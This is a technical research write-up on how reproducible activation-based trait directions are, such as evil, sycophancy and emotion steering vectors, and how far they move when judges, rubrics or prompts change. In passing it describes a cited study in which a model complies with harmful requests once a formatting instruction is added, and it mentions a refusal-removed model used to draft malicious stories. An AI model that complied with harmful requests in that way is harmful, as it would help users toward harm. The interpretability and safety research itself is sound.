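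The formula assumes that the texts are independent. Answers to the same question share a topic, so a thousand answers to twenty questions may be closer to twenty independent texts than to a thousand. For the same reason, researchers should split the data by question. If they split by answer, both halves contain the same questions and the ceiling comes out too high. The clinical study splits its data by patient.

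A split-half cosine also measures stability only across whatever differs between the halves. If both halves use the same five contrast prompts but different questions, a value of 0.95 shows that the direction would stay similar with new questions, but not with new prompts.

### Correcting for noise

Split-half cosines can also be used to estimate what the cosine between two judges would be with unlimited texts. The correction takes two steps. Each half contains only half the texts, so its direction is noisier than the one from the full data. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), which deals with the same problem in brain recordings, notes that an average over half the trials contains twice the noise, and uses the Spearman–Brown formula to adjust for it. If $r$ is the split-half cosine, the expected cosine between two independent estimates of full size is

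$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The same formula follows from Varshney's equation, since doubling the number of texts in each half replaces the 4 with a 2. The second step divides out the noise in both directions:

$$\cos_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}$$

Suppose the split-half cosine is 0.82 for judge A and 0.74 for judge B, which gives estimates of 0.90 and 0.85 for the full data. The square root of the product of these estimates is 0.88, the cosine we would expect from two judges with the same idea of sycophancy. If the observed cosine is 0.80, dividing it by 0.88 gives an estimate of about 0.91 without noise, and the angle between the two directions falls from 37 to 24 degrees. Dividing by 0.78, the figure from the uncorrected split-half cosines, would give 1.03, which is impossible for a cosine.

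Other fields use the same correction for correlations. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares people's ratings of how authentic images look with neural networks' predictions, and takes the square root of the product of the two reliabilities as the highest correlation it could observe. The correction can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines which questions models answer differently when irrelevant text precedes them. On one benchmark, each model's pattern had an average split-half correlation of 0.73, while the correlations between different models were near zero. Noise can't explain a gap that large, so the models were sensitive to different questions.

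The corrected number is less certain than the observed one because it also includes errors from the split-half cosines. When those cosines are low, a small error in them changes the corrected number a lot.

### When both judges label the same texts

The correction works only if the two directions come from separate texts. Researchers usually give both judges the same answers, so anything odd about those answers affects both directions. If the sample happens to contain many sycophantic answers about cooking, both directions tilt towards cooking.

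Two averages can share much of their random error. In the earlier example of two filters that kept 72 and 70 answers with 68 in common, the cosine between the random errors in the two averages is 0.96. It is still 0.70 for the two judges who filtered at random and shared 49 of 70 answers. If the labels define the classes and each judge marks half of the texts, the cosine between the errors equals the judges' Cohen's kappa.

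Let both directions have the same reliability $R$, and let $c$ be the cosine between their errors. The observed cosine is then

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx R \cos_{\text{true}} + (1-R)\,c$$

If the true cosine is 0.80, $R$ is 0.7 and $c$ is 0.9, the measured cosine would be 0.56 with separate texts and 0.83 with the same texts. Dividing 0.83 by 0.7 to correct for noise would give 1.19.

*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) describes a mild case of this bias. It compares each of 61 people's brain responses with a group average that includes that person, and reports that this overlap would produce a correlation of about 0.13 even if the recordings were pure noise.

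Varshney's main experiment has a similar problem. It compares a model's direction for refusing harmful requests before and after compression, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. With 8 bits the two directions had a cosine of 0.9999, well above the split-half cosine of 0.983, because both came from the same 89 prompts per class. With 4 bits the cosine was 0.965, which was below the compressed model's own split-half cosine of 0.980 by more than twice the spread between random splits, so Varshney concludes that compression rotated the direction. Because shared prompts raise the cosine, a value below the split-half cosine is strong evidence that two directions differ, but a value above it is only weak evidence that they agree.

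Researchers can avoid shared noise without collecting new texts. They randomly split the questions into two halves, compute judge A's direction from one half and judge B's from the other, and average the cosine between the two directions over many such splits. Dividing this average by the square root of the product of the judges' split-half cosines gives the corrected value. The Spearman–Brown step is unnecessary because every direction comes from half the questions. Researchers compute the split-half cosine separately for each judge because strict judges' directions are noisier.

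### Shuffled labels and resampled questions

A label-shuffled control shows how high the cosine between two judges' directions would be if one judge's labels carried no information. Researchers keep the texts and activations, randomly reassign judge B's labels, recompute B's direction and take its cosine with A's. They repeat this a thousand times to get a range to compare with the real cosine. Unlike random directions, the shuffled directions are computed from real activations, so they vary along the same few dimensions as those activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used their shuffled control only to test steering, not as a baseline for cosines.

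In the persona-vector procedure, the prompts sort answers into two groups before the judge filters them. Shuffling answers between the groups also undoes that sorting, so the real cosine will exceed the shuffled baseline even if the judge contributed nothing. A fairer control keeps the two groups and replaces the judge's filter with a random one that retains the same number of answers from each. If the directions from judges A and B have a cosine of 0.99, and the directions from judge A and a random filter have a cosine of 0.98, almost all of the agreement between the judges comes from the prompts.

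The cosine also needs a confidence interval. A simple way to get one is to randomly draw as many questions as the original set has, with repeats allowed, and include all the answers to each question drawn. Researchers then recompute both directions and their cosine, repeat the whole process about a thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the cosines. Drawing single answers instead would make the interval too narrow, because the usual 20 extraction questions and five contrast prompts give 100 combinations but only 20 independent questions. For split-half cosines, researchers have to split the questions before resampling, or copies of the same question can land in both halves.

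The spread over random splits can't replace this interval. Varshney points out that these splits aren't independent because they reuse the same data, so running more of them doesn't make the estimate more certain.

### Emotion directions in a speech model

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) compared a trait with itself and with other traits, using separate data for the two sides of each comparison. Kuli used Moshi, an open speech model that can listen and talk at the same time, and 800 English recordings for each of four emotions (angry, happy, sad and surprise) and for neutral speech, all from the same ten speakers. The model processed each recording as if it were producing the speech. Kuli averaged the activations near the end of each recording and subtracted the neutral average from each emotion's average.

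Kuli then divided the speakers into two groups of five and compared the directions from one group with those from the other. At layer 24, the two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.60. "Happy" had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with "surprise". For these emotions, changing the speakers moved the direction almost as much as changing the emotion did. With only five speakers in each group, a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. The cosine of "sad" with itself was 0.58 higher than with the next closest emotion, and "sad" was the only emotion that Kuli could reliably steer the model towards.

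The measured cosine of 0.65 between "angry" and "surprise" would have looked like excellent agreement against the random baseline. If the two directions are about equally reproducible, correcting for noise raises the estimate to about 0.92. A linear probe at the same layer still distinguished angry from surprised recordings 88% of the time for speakers it had not been trained on. The model therefore represents the difference between the two emotions, but most of each direction is something they share.

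Kuli found that the cosines between directions for different emotions were roughly a third lower when the directions came from separate speakers, five for each emotion, than when both came from the same ten. Kuli attributes this drop to speaker identity, but some of it is probably due to noise, because directions from five speakers are noisier than directions from ten. By the Spearman–Brown formula, going from ten speakers to five would lower the cosines by 18 to 20% even if the emotions had never shared a voice.

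Kuli also removed the component that the four directions had most in common, and the cosine between "angry" and "happy" fell from 0.69 to −0.56. This doesn't make them opposites, because the removal itself can produce a cosine near that value. "Sad" had little of the shared component, so the removal mainly affected the other three directions. Three directions spaced evenly around a shared axis have cosines of −0.5 with one another once that axis is removed.

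### Directions from text and from images

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues report split-half cosines for a wider set of directions, covering eight concepts, such as happy versus sad and clean versus dirty, in three models that generate both text and images. For each concept they computed one direction from 100 pairs of short sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images. Nearly all the directions had split-half cosines of at least 0.91. The exceptions were the image directions for emotion and for left versus right in two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, with values between 0.45 and 0.84. The sentence pairs followed a fixed template and differed only in the last word, which probably raised the split-half cosines of the text directions.

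We can use these figures to check whether noise explains the distance between the text and image directions. In UniAR's middle layers, the two directions for happy versus sad had a cosine of 0.47. Split-half cosines of 0.91 step up to 0.95, so correcting for noise raises 0.47 to no more than 0.49. Noise therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two directions. In Emu3.5, the cosine was 0.09. Even if its image direction had the lowest of all the split-half cosines, 0.45, the corrected value would be only 0.12.

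Zeng, Subramani and colleagues count a cosine as above the random baseline if it exceeds two standard deviations, which is about 0.03. The cosine of 0.09 in Emu3.5 is six standard deviations, so it counts, although the two directions are 85 degrees apart. Cosines can also be low within text alone. For each of three models, Nguyen and colleagues built two directions for mentioning the professor's opinion, one from the model's own answers and one from templated texts. The cosine between them was 0.80 in the largest model, 0.26 in the smallest and −0.01 in the third, which is what two random directions would give. The −0.01 could mean that the two methods find different things or that one of the directions is mostly noise, and split-half cosines would help to tell which.

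## What happens when the judge model changes

In an appendix to their pretraining study, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether a trait direction depends on the judge. They had used GPT-4.1-mini to filter their texts and score the steered output. They repeated both steps with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from a different company, and compared the resulting directions. A limited search found no other study that makes this comparison, so the direct evidence is limited to two judges, four traits and one model, OLMo-3-7B.

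### One procedure, two judges

Both judges used the same rubric, with an instruction to consider only the trait in question, and both filtered the texts for coherence. The prompts, cutoffs, layers and steering strengths stayed the same, so the judge changed for filtering and scoring but not for choosing the layer and strength.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the judges on the evil trait in three elicitation formats. The base model continued either a sentence about a character with a given description, a short story, or a dialogue, in at most 64 tokens.

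| Elicitation format | Pairs that passed the filter | Cosine between the two judges' directions | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character description | 72% | 0.994 | 6° |
| Story | 28% | 0.983 | 11° |
| Dialogue | 14% | 0.928 | 22° |

Changing the judge model for the sycophancy, impoliteness and humour traits also produced directions close to the originals, with a cosine of at least 0.93 for every trait. Changing the elicitation format moved the evil direction much further, to cosines below 0.5.

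Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the directions are "robust to the choice of judge model". That seems right for this procedure and these two judges. But the result is much weaker evidence that the two judges rate evil by the same standard, because the judges only filtered texts that the prompts had already sorted. For example, one positive prompt describes a man who finds satisfaction in other people's pain, and its negative counterpart describes a natural helper. The comparison also lacks a baseline direction computed from randomly filtered texts.

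Some of the agreement may come from filtering for coherence rather than for evil. OLMo-3-7B is a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and its texts often drift. One steered text that Moskvoretskii and colleagues print scored 90.9 for evil but 18.8 for coherence. Two judges that score evil differently could still reject the same garbled texts, and the cosines don't separate this effect from agreement about evil.

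### How much the judges must have agreed

The cosines alone don't show how many texts the judges agreed on, but we can estimate the number from the published figures. The estimates below are our calculations, not findings of the study.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't specify whether both judges scored the same texts or the model wrote new ones for DeepSeek. New texts would add sampling noise. By Varshney's formula, two independent samples of 72 pairs have an expected cosine of 0.994 only if the class averages lie about 2.1 standard deviations apart in a typical dimension, a wider gap than any that Varshney measured between harmful and harmless requests. Averaging over a whole text could widen the gap, but it seems more likely that the judges scored the same texts.

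Suppose they did, and suppose they also had the same idea of evil, so that any difference between their directions is noise from the texts that only one of them kept. The formula for shared texts then becomes

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx 1 - (1-R)(1-c)$$

Here $R$ is the expected cosine between directions from two independent sets of texts, and $c$ is the share of kept texts that the judges have in common. For dialogues, $(1-R)(1-c)$ has to be 0.072. If each judge kept 14 dialogues and they shared 11 of them, $R$ would be 0.66, which means a noisy direction. If they shared 8, $R$ would be 0.83. If they shared only 2, as they would by random choice, $R$ would be 0.92. So a cosine of 0.928 is consistent both with judges who agree on most dialogues and with judges who agree no better than chance. Publishing the list of texts each judge kept would distinguish these cases.

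### Why dialogues gave the lowest cosine

The cosines follow the order of the pass rates, as expected, because an average over fewer texts is noisier. The term $1-R$ is roughly inversely proportional to the number of texts kept. If the judges disagreed on the same share of texts in every format, the shortfall from a perfect cosine should be 72/28, or about 2.6, times as large for stories as for descriptions, and at most 72/14, or about 5.1, times as large for dialogues as for descriptions.

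The measured shortfalls are 0.006 for descriptions, 0.017 for stories and 0.072 for dialogues. The story shortfall is 2.8 times the description shortfall, and the smaller number of texts explains almost all of that difference. The dialogue shortfall is 12 times the description shortfall, more than double what the number of texts can explain.

The most likely reason for the rest is that the judges disagreed on a larger share of the dialogues. If they disagreed on 10% of the descriptions they kept, they would have to disagree on about 23% of the dialogues. This is plausible, since a format in which few texts pass may also have many texts near the cutoff. Dialogues are also harder to score. In one steered dialogue that Moskvoretskii and colleagues print, the model writes lines for both Alex, who advises his friend Peter to log in to a colleague's laptop, and Peter, who asks whether Alex is insane.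 One judge might score Alex's advice while another scores the whole exchange, including Peter's objection. This explanation is an inference from three cosines, and a weaker evil signal in the dialogues would also fit them.

### When the judge finds nothing to keep

If too little text passes the filter, there is no direction to compare, as happened at several early checkpoints. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-3-7B wrote coherent continuations to the evil prompts, but too few of them passed GPT-4.1-mini's trait filter to build a direction. The first evil direction appeared at 12.6 billion tokens. Humour had a direction at 29.4 billion tokens, none at 37.7 billion and one again at 41.9 billion.

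The gap for humour suggests that only a few texts were near the cutoff, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could have changed which checkpoints got a direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' main finding is that trait directions form within the first 0.22% of pretraining, a date they already call conservative. With a more lenient judge, evil might have had a direction at 8.4 billion tokens, or 0.14% of pretraining. They compared formats and judges on the finished base model, where far more texts pass, so the comparison doesn't show how much the dates depend on the judge.

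### Labellers that define the classes

A change of judge should matter more when the labels decide which texts are positive. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *From Signals to Transfer*, although their "trait" was whether a model's answer is correct. They trained small probes on the internal signals of Qwen-3-8B, including its activations, to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, using about 1,000 questions from each of three quiz datasets.

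Srey and colleagues compared three ways of labelling the answers used to train probes. ROUGE counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. AlignScore is a model that rates whether two texts are factually consistent. The third labeller was a judge model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The researchers kept the test labels fixed and measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently scored highest.

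Cosines between the probes are not reported, but the AUROC scores carry information about direction. A linear probe ranks answers by their position along its direction, and making the direction longer or moving the cutoff doesn't change the ranking. So if two linear probes use the same signals but score differently on the same test, they must point in different directions. We can't tell from the scores whether the labellers' criteria rotated the direction or mislabelled answers made it noisier.

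Using ROUGE's labels would probably rotate the direction at least somewhat, because ROUGE's errors follow a pattern. On 100 answers to the science questions, the judge agreed with a human 94% of the time, the standard version of ROUGE 55%, and ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, 32%. A one-word answer contains no pair of words, so ROUGE-2 marks it wrong even when it is right. A probe trained on those labels would partly learn to detect short answers.

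The judge's lead may be somewhat inflated. Srey and colleagues use the judge's labels as the ground truth, which favours a probe trained on that judge's labels. The judge agreed closely with the human, so this advantage can't account for much of the gap on the science questions. The comparison is still weak evidence about what happens when one competent judge replaces another, because word counting is much cruder than any judge model.

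Srey and colleagues also checked a second judge, GPT-5.4-Mini. Both judges agreed with a human on at least 90% of the quiz answers. They differed more on claims from longer texts about people, artworks and books. Gemini labelled all 104 claims in the sample about books as true. With no claims labelled false, it is impossible to compute a difference of means or train a useful probe. Srey and colleagues therefore used Gemini for the quiz answers and GPT-5.4-Mini for the longer texts. They don't compare probes trained on the two judges' labels for the same task.

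### A filter that keeps 2% of the prompts

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used a judge to build a direction for a more specific behaviour. OLMo 2 7B sometimes complies with a harmful request if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It learned to do this in a late training stage that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Xiao and Aranguri wanted to find the pairs responsible.

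They had Grok 4.1 write 8,000 harmful prompts. For each prompt they collected 100 answers with a formatting instruction and 100 without it, from the model before this training stage and from the model after it. GPT-5-mini scored every answer for toxicity from 0 to 100. A prompt qualified only if the earlier model's answers scored 0 in both conditions, and the later model's answers scored 0 without the formatting instruction and above 0 with it. For each of the 150 prompts that qualified, they ran two answers through the earlier model, a harmful one written by the later model and a harmless one written by the earlier model, and took the difference between the activations. The direction is the average of these 150 differences.

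The judge acts mostly as a filter here, because harmful answers always come from the later model and harmless ones from the earlier model. But the filter keeps fewer than 2% of the prompts, so the choice of judge could matter a lot. If one harmless answer scoring above 0 is enough to reject a prompt, each accepted prompt needs 300 scores of exactly 0. Under that rule, a second judge that randomly gave a score of 1 or 2 to one harmless answer in a hundred would reject 95% of the prompts that GPT-5-mini accepted, leaving about 7 of the 150. A direction from 7 prompts would be noisy, even though the two judges would hardly disagree about toxicity. If the second judge instead gave higher scores to answers about one subject, such as weapons, it would reject the prompts about that subject and the direction would shift towards the others.

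Other features of the procedure would also make two judges' directions look alike. Xiao and Aranguri found that the later model uses about six times as much bold type as the earlier one, and these formatting differences will enter the direction whichever judge picks the prompts. The direction does capture more than formatting, since adding it to the earlier model raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed it on requests without one.

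Xiao and Aranguri also used the direction to reduce harmful answers. They ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's two answers matched the direction. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining the model cut its rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut the rate to 1.7%. GPT-5-mini scored these results too, and Xiao and Aranguri did not build the direction with a second judge. If GPT-5-mini fails to detect some kind of harm, the prompts used to build the direction may not include ones that elicit it, and the measured rates would not count it.

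### Rewording the rubric

None of these studies changes only the wording of the rubric while keeping the judge and the texts the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted their rubric to each elicitation format, but the texts changed too.

Xiao and Aranguri come closest, in a comparison that doesn't involve directions. As an alternative to ranking the training pairs by a direction, they had a judge model score the answers and ranked each pair by the difference in scores. They used one rubric that covered only toxicity and another that reserved high scores for answers that were harmful and also followed the user's specific instructions. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after retraining.

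| Change to the training data | Toxicity rubric | Toxicity and instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Remove 12,000 pairs | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Swap answers in 3,000 pairs | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Swap answers in 12,000 pairs | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Swap answers in 30,000 pairs | 3.7% | 2.5% |

Xiao and Aranguri conclude that the second criterion generally made the ranking worse, but the longer rubric did better in three of the six comparisons. Most of the differences are also small compared with the variation between retraining runs. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, depending on how many they removed.

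The two rubrics ranked different examples highest, but retraining did not give clearly different results. The preferred answers in the training pairs came from many language models. For each rubric, Xiao and Aranguri listed the four models whose answers were most overrepresented among the top 3,000 pairs, and only two models appear on both lists.

Rewording the judge's instructions should affect a trait direction differently depending on whether it changes the judge's strictness or its criteria. Replacing "shows any wish to harm" with "shows a strong wish to harm" should matter less than adding selfishness to the definition of evil. In the persona-vector procedure, even adding selfishness should make little difference, because it would only let some merely selfish texts through a filter that 72% of texts already pass.

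Testing this would take little work, because the texts and their activations already exist. Scoring 100 positive and 100 negative texts with ten wordings of the rubric would require 2,000 trait scores and no further runs of the model under study. Researchers would also need to run one wording several times, because judge models don't always give the same score twice. A text that scores 48 in one run and 53 in the next can enter or leave the average even though the rubric hasn't changed.

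## What happens when the prompts or the trait description change

Changing the prompts moves a trait direction much more than changing the judge. The two judges in the previous comparison filtered texts from the same prompts, whereas new prompts produce different texts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found angles of more than 60 degrees between directions for evil from different elicitation formats, compared with at most 22 degrees between the two judges' directions within one format.

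### Three ways to elicit evil

In the description format, the prompt describes Alex's character and then begins a sentence about a situation, such as finding a neighbour's wallet. In the dialogue format, the prompt contains a few example conversations that establish what Alex is like, followed by a short everyday exchange that stops just before Alex's next turn. Moskvoretskii and colleagues drafted the conversations with GPT-5.1 and edited them by hand, so that the evil and harmless examples had the same informal style.

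In the story format, the model reads example stories and then continues a neutral scenario, such as a person gaining access to a lot of private information. The strongest language models routinely refused to write malicious example stories, so the researchers drafted them with a version of Llama 3 8B that had its refusals removed, then filtered and rewrote the drafts. Two to five example stories worked better than one. Because this process took so much work, the researchers compared the formats only for the evil trait.

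Every pair of formats gave a cosine below 0.5 in both OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. For OLMo-3-7B, when the judge also changed between formats, the cosines were 0.47 for descriptions and dialogues, 0.48 for descriptions and stories, and 0.43 for dialogues and stories.

Noise explains only a small part of these angles. In the noisiest case considered for the judge comparison, two independent sets of 14 dialogues would give directions with a cosine of 0.66. If the evil signal is equally strong in all formats, the cosine would be 0.80 for sets of 28 stories and 0.91 for sets of 72 descriptions. Correcting for that much noise raises the three cosines to between 0.57 and 0.61, so the angles are still more than 50 degrees.

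The general style of a format can't be the reason either, because the subtraction removes it. The direction then reflects how evil texts differ from harmless ones within that format. An evil character in a dialogue may mostly give bad advice, while one in a story may mostly do harm directly. Anything else the evil texts had in common would also enter the direction.

As a rough model, suppose each direction is the sum of a part shared by all formats and a part specific to its own format, with all these parts at right angles to each other. A cosine of 0.46 then means the shared part makes up 46% of the squared length, so the format-specific part is slightly longer than the shared one. All three directions still raised evil scores in the other formats.

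### Seven prompt types for the same questions

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared prompts without a judge. It used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a behaviour. For example, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted. The datasets mark which answer shows the behaviour, so the labels stayed the same throughout.

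Each prompt type combines up to three ingredients:

- a filled-in answer, where the positive text ends with the short-sighted choice and the negative text with the patient one
- an instruction to show the behaviour or to avoid it
- five worked examples that show the behaviour or avoid it

There are seven ways to use at least one ingredient. When the answer is filled in, Braun reads the activation at the answer token. Otherwise he reads it at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. He computes each direction from 250 questions.

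| Prompt types compared | Cosines |
|---|---|
| Filled-in answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| All four types with a filled-in answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| The three types without a filled-in answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All seven types | 0.07 to 0.86 |

The cosine of 0.07 must come from comparing a prompt type with a filled-in answer to one without, because the cosines within each group are all higher. Some of that distance probably has little to do with the behaviour, because, as Braun points out, a model about to choose an answer performs a different computation from one that has just read an answer.

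The cosine of 0.25 is more informative because the reading position is the same. It must involve the prompt type with only a filled-in answer, since the other three types in that group have cosines of at least 0.61 with one another. Adding an instruction or examples to the same kind of question therefore turned the direction by up to 76 degrees, although the labels were unchanged. Even raters who agreed on every label could get very different directions if they used different prompts.

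Sampling noise was small. With only a filled-in answer, the direction from 150 questions had a cosine above 0.95 with the direction from 500 for most behaviours. The 150 questions were among the 500, which inflates the cosine. Allowing for this overlap, the directions from two separate sets of 250 questions would still have a cosine of about 0.91 or more.

### Agreement within one prompt type

Braun also measured how consistent the questions were within each set. For every question $i$, he took the difference $\Delta_i$ between the positive and negative activations. The directional agreement is the average cosine between these differences and the final direction $v$:

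$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_i, v)$$

Behaviours with higher agreement were easier to steer, and steering them had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions. Agreement was modest even for the easiest behaviours, where a single difference was typically about twice as long as the average of all the differences. For the hardest, it was more than four times as long. If the differences are about equally long, the directional agreement is one divided by this ratio, so about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest.

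A high split-half cosine within one prompt type doesn't mean that another type would give the same direction. Prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer needed the fewest questions to give a stable direction, probably because the instruction has nearly the same effect on every question. For most behaviours, ten questions were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the direction from 500. Yet the directions from the three prompt types without a filled-in answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another.

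No prompt type steered best overall. Braun tested all the directions on plain questions. These match the prompt type that has only a filled-in answer, so the test may have favoured that type. He attributes unreliable steering mainly to how the model represents a behaviour, because better prompts didn't solve the problem.

### A different model writes the prompts

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the model that writes the contrast prompts. They built ten directions for the Big Five personality dimensions, one for each end of each dimension, such as "outgoing" and "solitary". They replaced the original prompts, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, with prompts from three small open models, and steered LLaMA-3-8B with the resulting directions. They reported average scores on PersonalityBench, a test of how well a model expresses a requested personality.

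| Model that wrote the prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

The directions worked with every prompt writer, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a particular one. However, the size of the benefit varied with the writer. Asking the model to adopt the personality, without steering, scores 8.39. Steering with Claude's prompts adds 1.21 points to that score, while steering with the smallest model's prompts adds 0.54, less than half as much.

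These scores don't show how far the directions moved, because the study reports no cosines between them. A weak writer may produce prompts that bring out the trait less clearly, which would shorten the direction or make it noisier. It may also misunderstand the trait, which would rotate the direction. Prompt quality is a plausible explanation, since the scores fall steadily as the writer gets smaller. Comparing two equally capable writers that understand a trait differently would better test the effect of interpretation.

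### A different description of the same trait

The trait description shapes the prompts, questions and rubric, and published descriptions of the same trait differ. Robertson and colleagues define a sycophantic model as one that emphasises "praise and agreement" to satisfy the user. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a definition that is mainly about replacing the truth with what the listener wants to hear, and it doesn't mention praise. A prompt describing a character who flatters people without saying anything false could fit the first definition but not the second.

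The name and the description of a trait can also suggest different things. Feng and colleagues describe their "careless" trait as spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation. A writer who followed the description might create a relaxed improviser, while one who went by the name might create a negligent worker. Feng and colleagues found that the careless and nervous directions point partly the same way, and suggest that the model has learned from texts in which anxious people pay less attention. The two directions might be more alike if "careless" were written as negligent than if it were written as relaxed.

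None of these studies builds two directions from two descriptions of one trait in the same model. Directions from different studies can't be compared instead, because a cosine between vectors from two different models has no meaning. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation for judges with different criteria, if one description covers only false agreement and another adds praise at half the weight, their directions would have a cosine of 0.89.

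Adding selfishness to the description of evil should have a larger effect than adding it only to the rubric, because the prompts may then describe selfish characters. As a result, every positive text may contain selfishness.

### Prompts that disagree and directions that rotate

A trait direction is an average over prompts and questions, and either can make it unstable. Robertson and colleagues tried to separate these causes with a measure they call concept granularity. They used five pairs of contrast prompts and 100 questions for each of their 20 traits, and computed the difference between the positive and negative activations for all 500 combinations. They read these activations at the last token of the prompt. Granularity at one layer is

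$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average cosine between differences from the same question but different prompt pairs, and $A$ is the average cosine over all pairs of differences. Fewer than 1% of these pairs share a question, so $A$ mostly measures agreement across questions. The published value for each trait is the average of $G$ over the layers.

Two invented traits could both have $A = 0.4$ for different reasons. For the first, $\gamma$ is also 0.4 and $G$ is 1, so the directions from two prompts are no more similar on the same question than on different questions. For the second, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $G$ is 2, so different prompts give similar directions on the same question, but those directions change from question to question. This could happen if flattery about a poem and false agreement about a medical claim had different representations. Better prompts wouldn't help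 with the second trait, because no single vector fits all the questions.

The measured values are much closer together, from 0.73 to 1.30. For sycophancy, they are 0.97 in Gemma 3 27B, 1.06 in Llama 3.3 70B and 1.00 in Gemma 2 2B. For evil, they are 1.02, 1.19 and 1.18 in the same models.

Granularity can fall below 1, even though answers to the same question should have more in common than answers to different questions. This happens because $\gamma$ only compares different prompt pairs, while a fifth of the comparisons across questions use the same prompt pair twice. If each prompt pair has strong peculiarities, these comparisons raise $A$ above $\gamma$. Low granularity can therefore mean that different prompt pairs give different directions, and it doesn't guarantee that the direction would stay similar if the prompts changed.

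The trait "hallucinating" has the lowest granularity of all, 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 2B, where its granularity is 0.89, the directions from two of its five prompt pairs pointed away from the other three at most layers. When Robertson and colleagues left out these outliers, the best steering result in Gemma 2 2B improved by 3.2 points. In Gemma 3 27B, some of the outliers were different prompt pairs, and leaving them out lowered the result by 1.3 points at the same layer and strength.

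Granularity predicts some of the difficulty of steering. Robertson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.44 between granularity and the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result found, and a correlation of −0.46 between granularity and that best result. The rank correlations are 0.37 and −0.46. Granularity therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in either measure.

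These figures pool three models, so differences between the models could have produced the correlations. Within each model, the published values for individual traits give a rank correlation between granularity and the best steering result of −0.38 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.51 for Gemma 2 2B. The correlation is negative in all three models, although with only 20 traits the weakest could be due to chance.

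### Five prompts against a hundred questions

Robertson and colleagues also measured how much of the variation among the 500 differences came from each source, this time using activations averaged over the answers. On average, 42% came from the question, 16% from the prompt pair and 42% from the particular combination of the two. They conclude that the prompts matter little. Giving the five prompt pairs different weights also left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine above 0.99.

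These percentages make the prompts look less important than they are, because the study has 100 questions and only five prompt pairs. If the differences varied at random, the same method would assign about 20% of the variation to the questions and less than 1% to the prompts. A standard correction changes the shares to roughly 31% for the questions, 19% for the prompts and half for the combinations.

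The stability of the final direction also depends on how many prompts and questions are averaged. Averaging over 100 questions cancels most of their peculiarities, but averaging over five prompts cancels much less. Based on the corrected shares, the prompts contribute about 12 times as much variance to the final direction as the questions. They would still contribute more than twice as much with the 20 questions of the original persona-vector procedure.

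Suppose two single differences typically have a cosine of 0.3. A direction built from 100 new questions and the same prompts would then have a cosine of about 0.99 with the original. With five new prompt pairs and the same questions, the cosine would be about 0.92. The second figure assumes that the new prompts vary as much as the existing five, all of which GPT-5 wrote from one description. Prompts by another writer might differ more. Reweighting the existing five can't test for this, because whatever they have in common stays in the direction.

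### Why prompts matter more than judges

The table puts the cosines from these comparisons next to those for a change of judge.

| What changed | Model | Cosine with the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, with the same format and prompts | OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Weights of the same five prompt pairs | Gemma 3 27B | Above 0.99 |
| Prompt type, read at the same answer token | Llama 2-7B-Chat | 0.25 to 0.86 |
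| Elicitation format | OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B | Below 0.5 |

Only the OLMo-3-7B figures allow a direct comparison between changing the judge and changing the format for the same trait, evil. Even there, the change in format was larger, because a story and a dialogue are very different kinds of text, while both judges were capable models that followed the same rubric. Rewording a character description might change the direction as little as switching judges did.

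The prompts are also likely to matter more than the judge whenever labels act as a filter. A new judge adds some texts to each average and drops others, but most may stay, whereas a new format replaces all of them. In the rough model above, every evil dialogue contains both the part of evil that all formats share and a part specific to dialogues. Rejecting some dialogues doesn't remove the dialogue-specific part from the rest, so both judges' directions contain it, which contributes to the high cosine between them.

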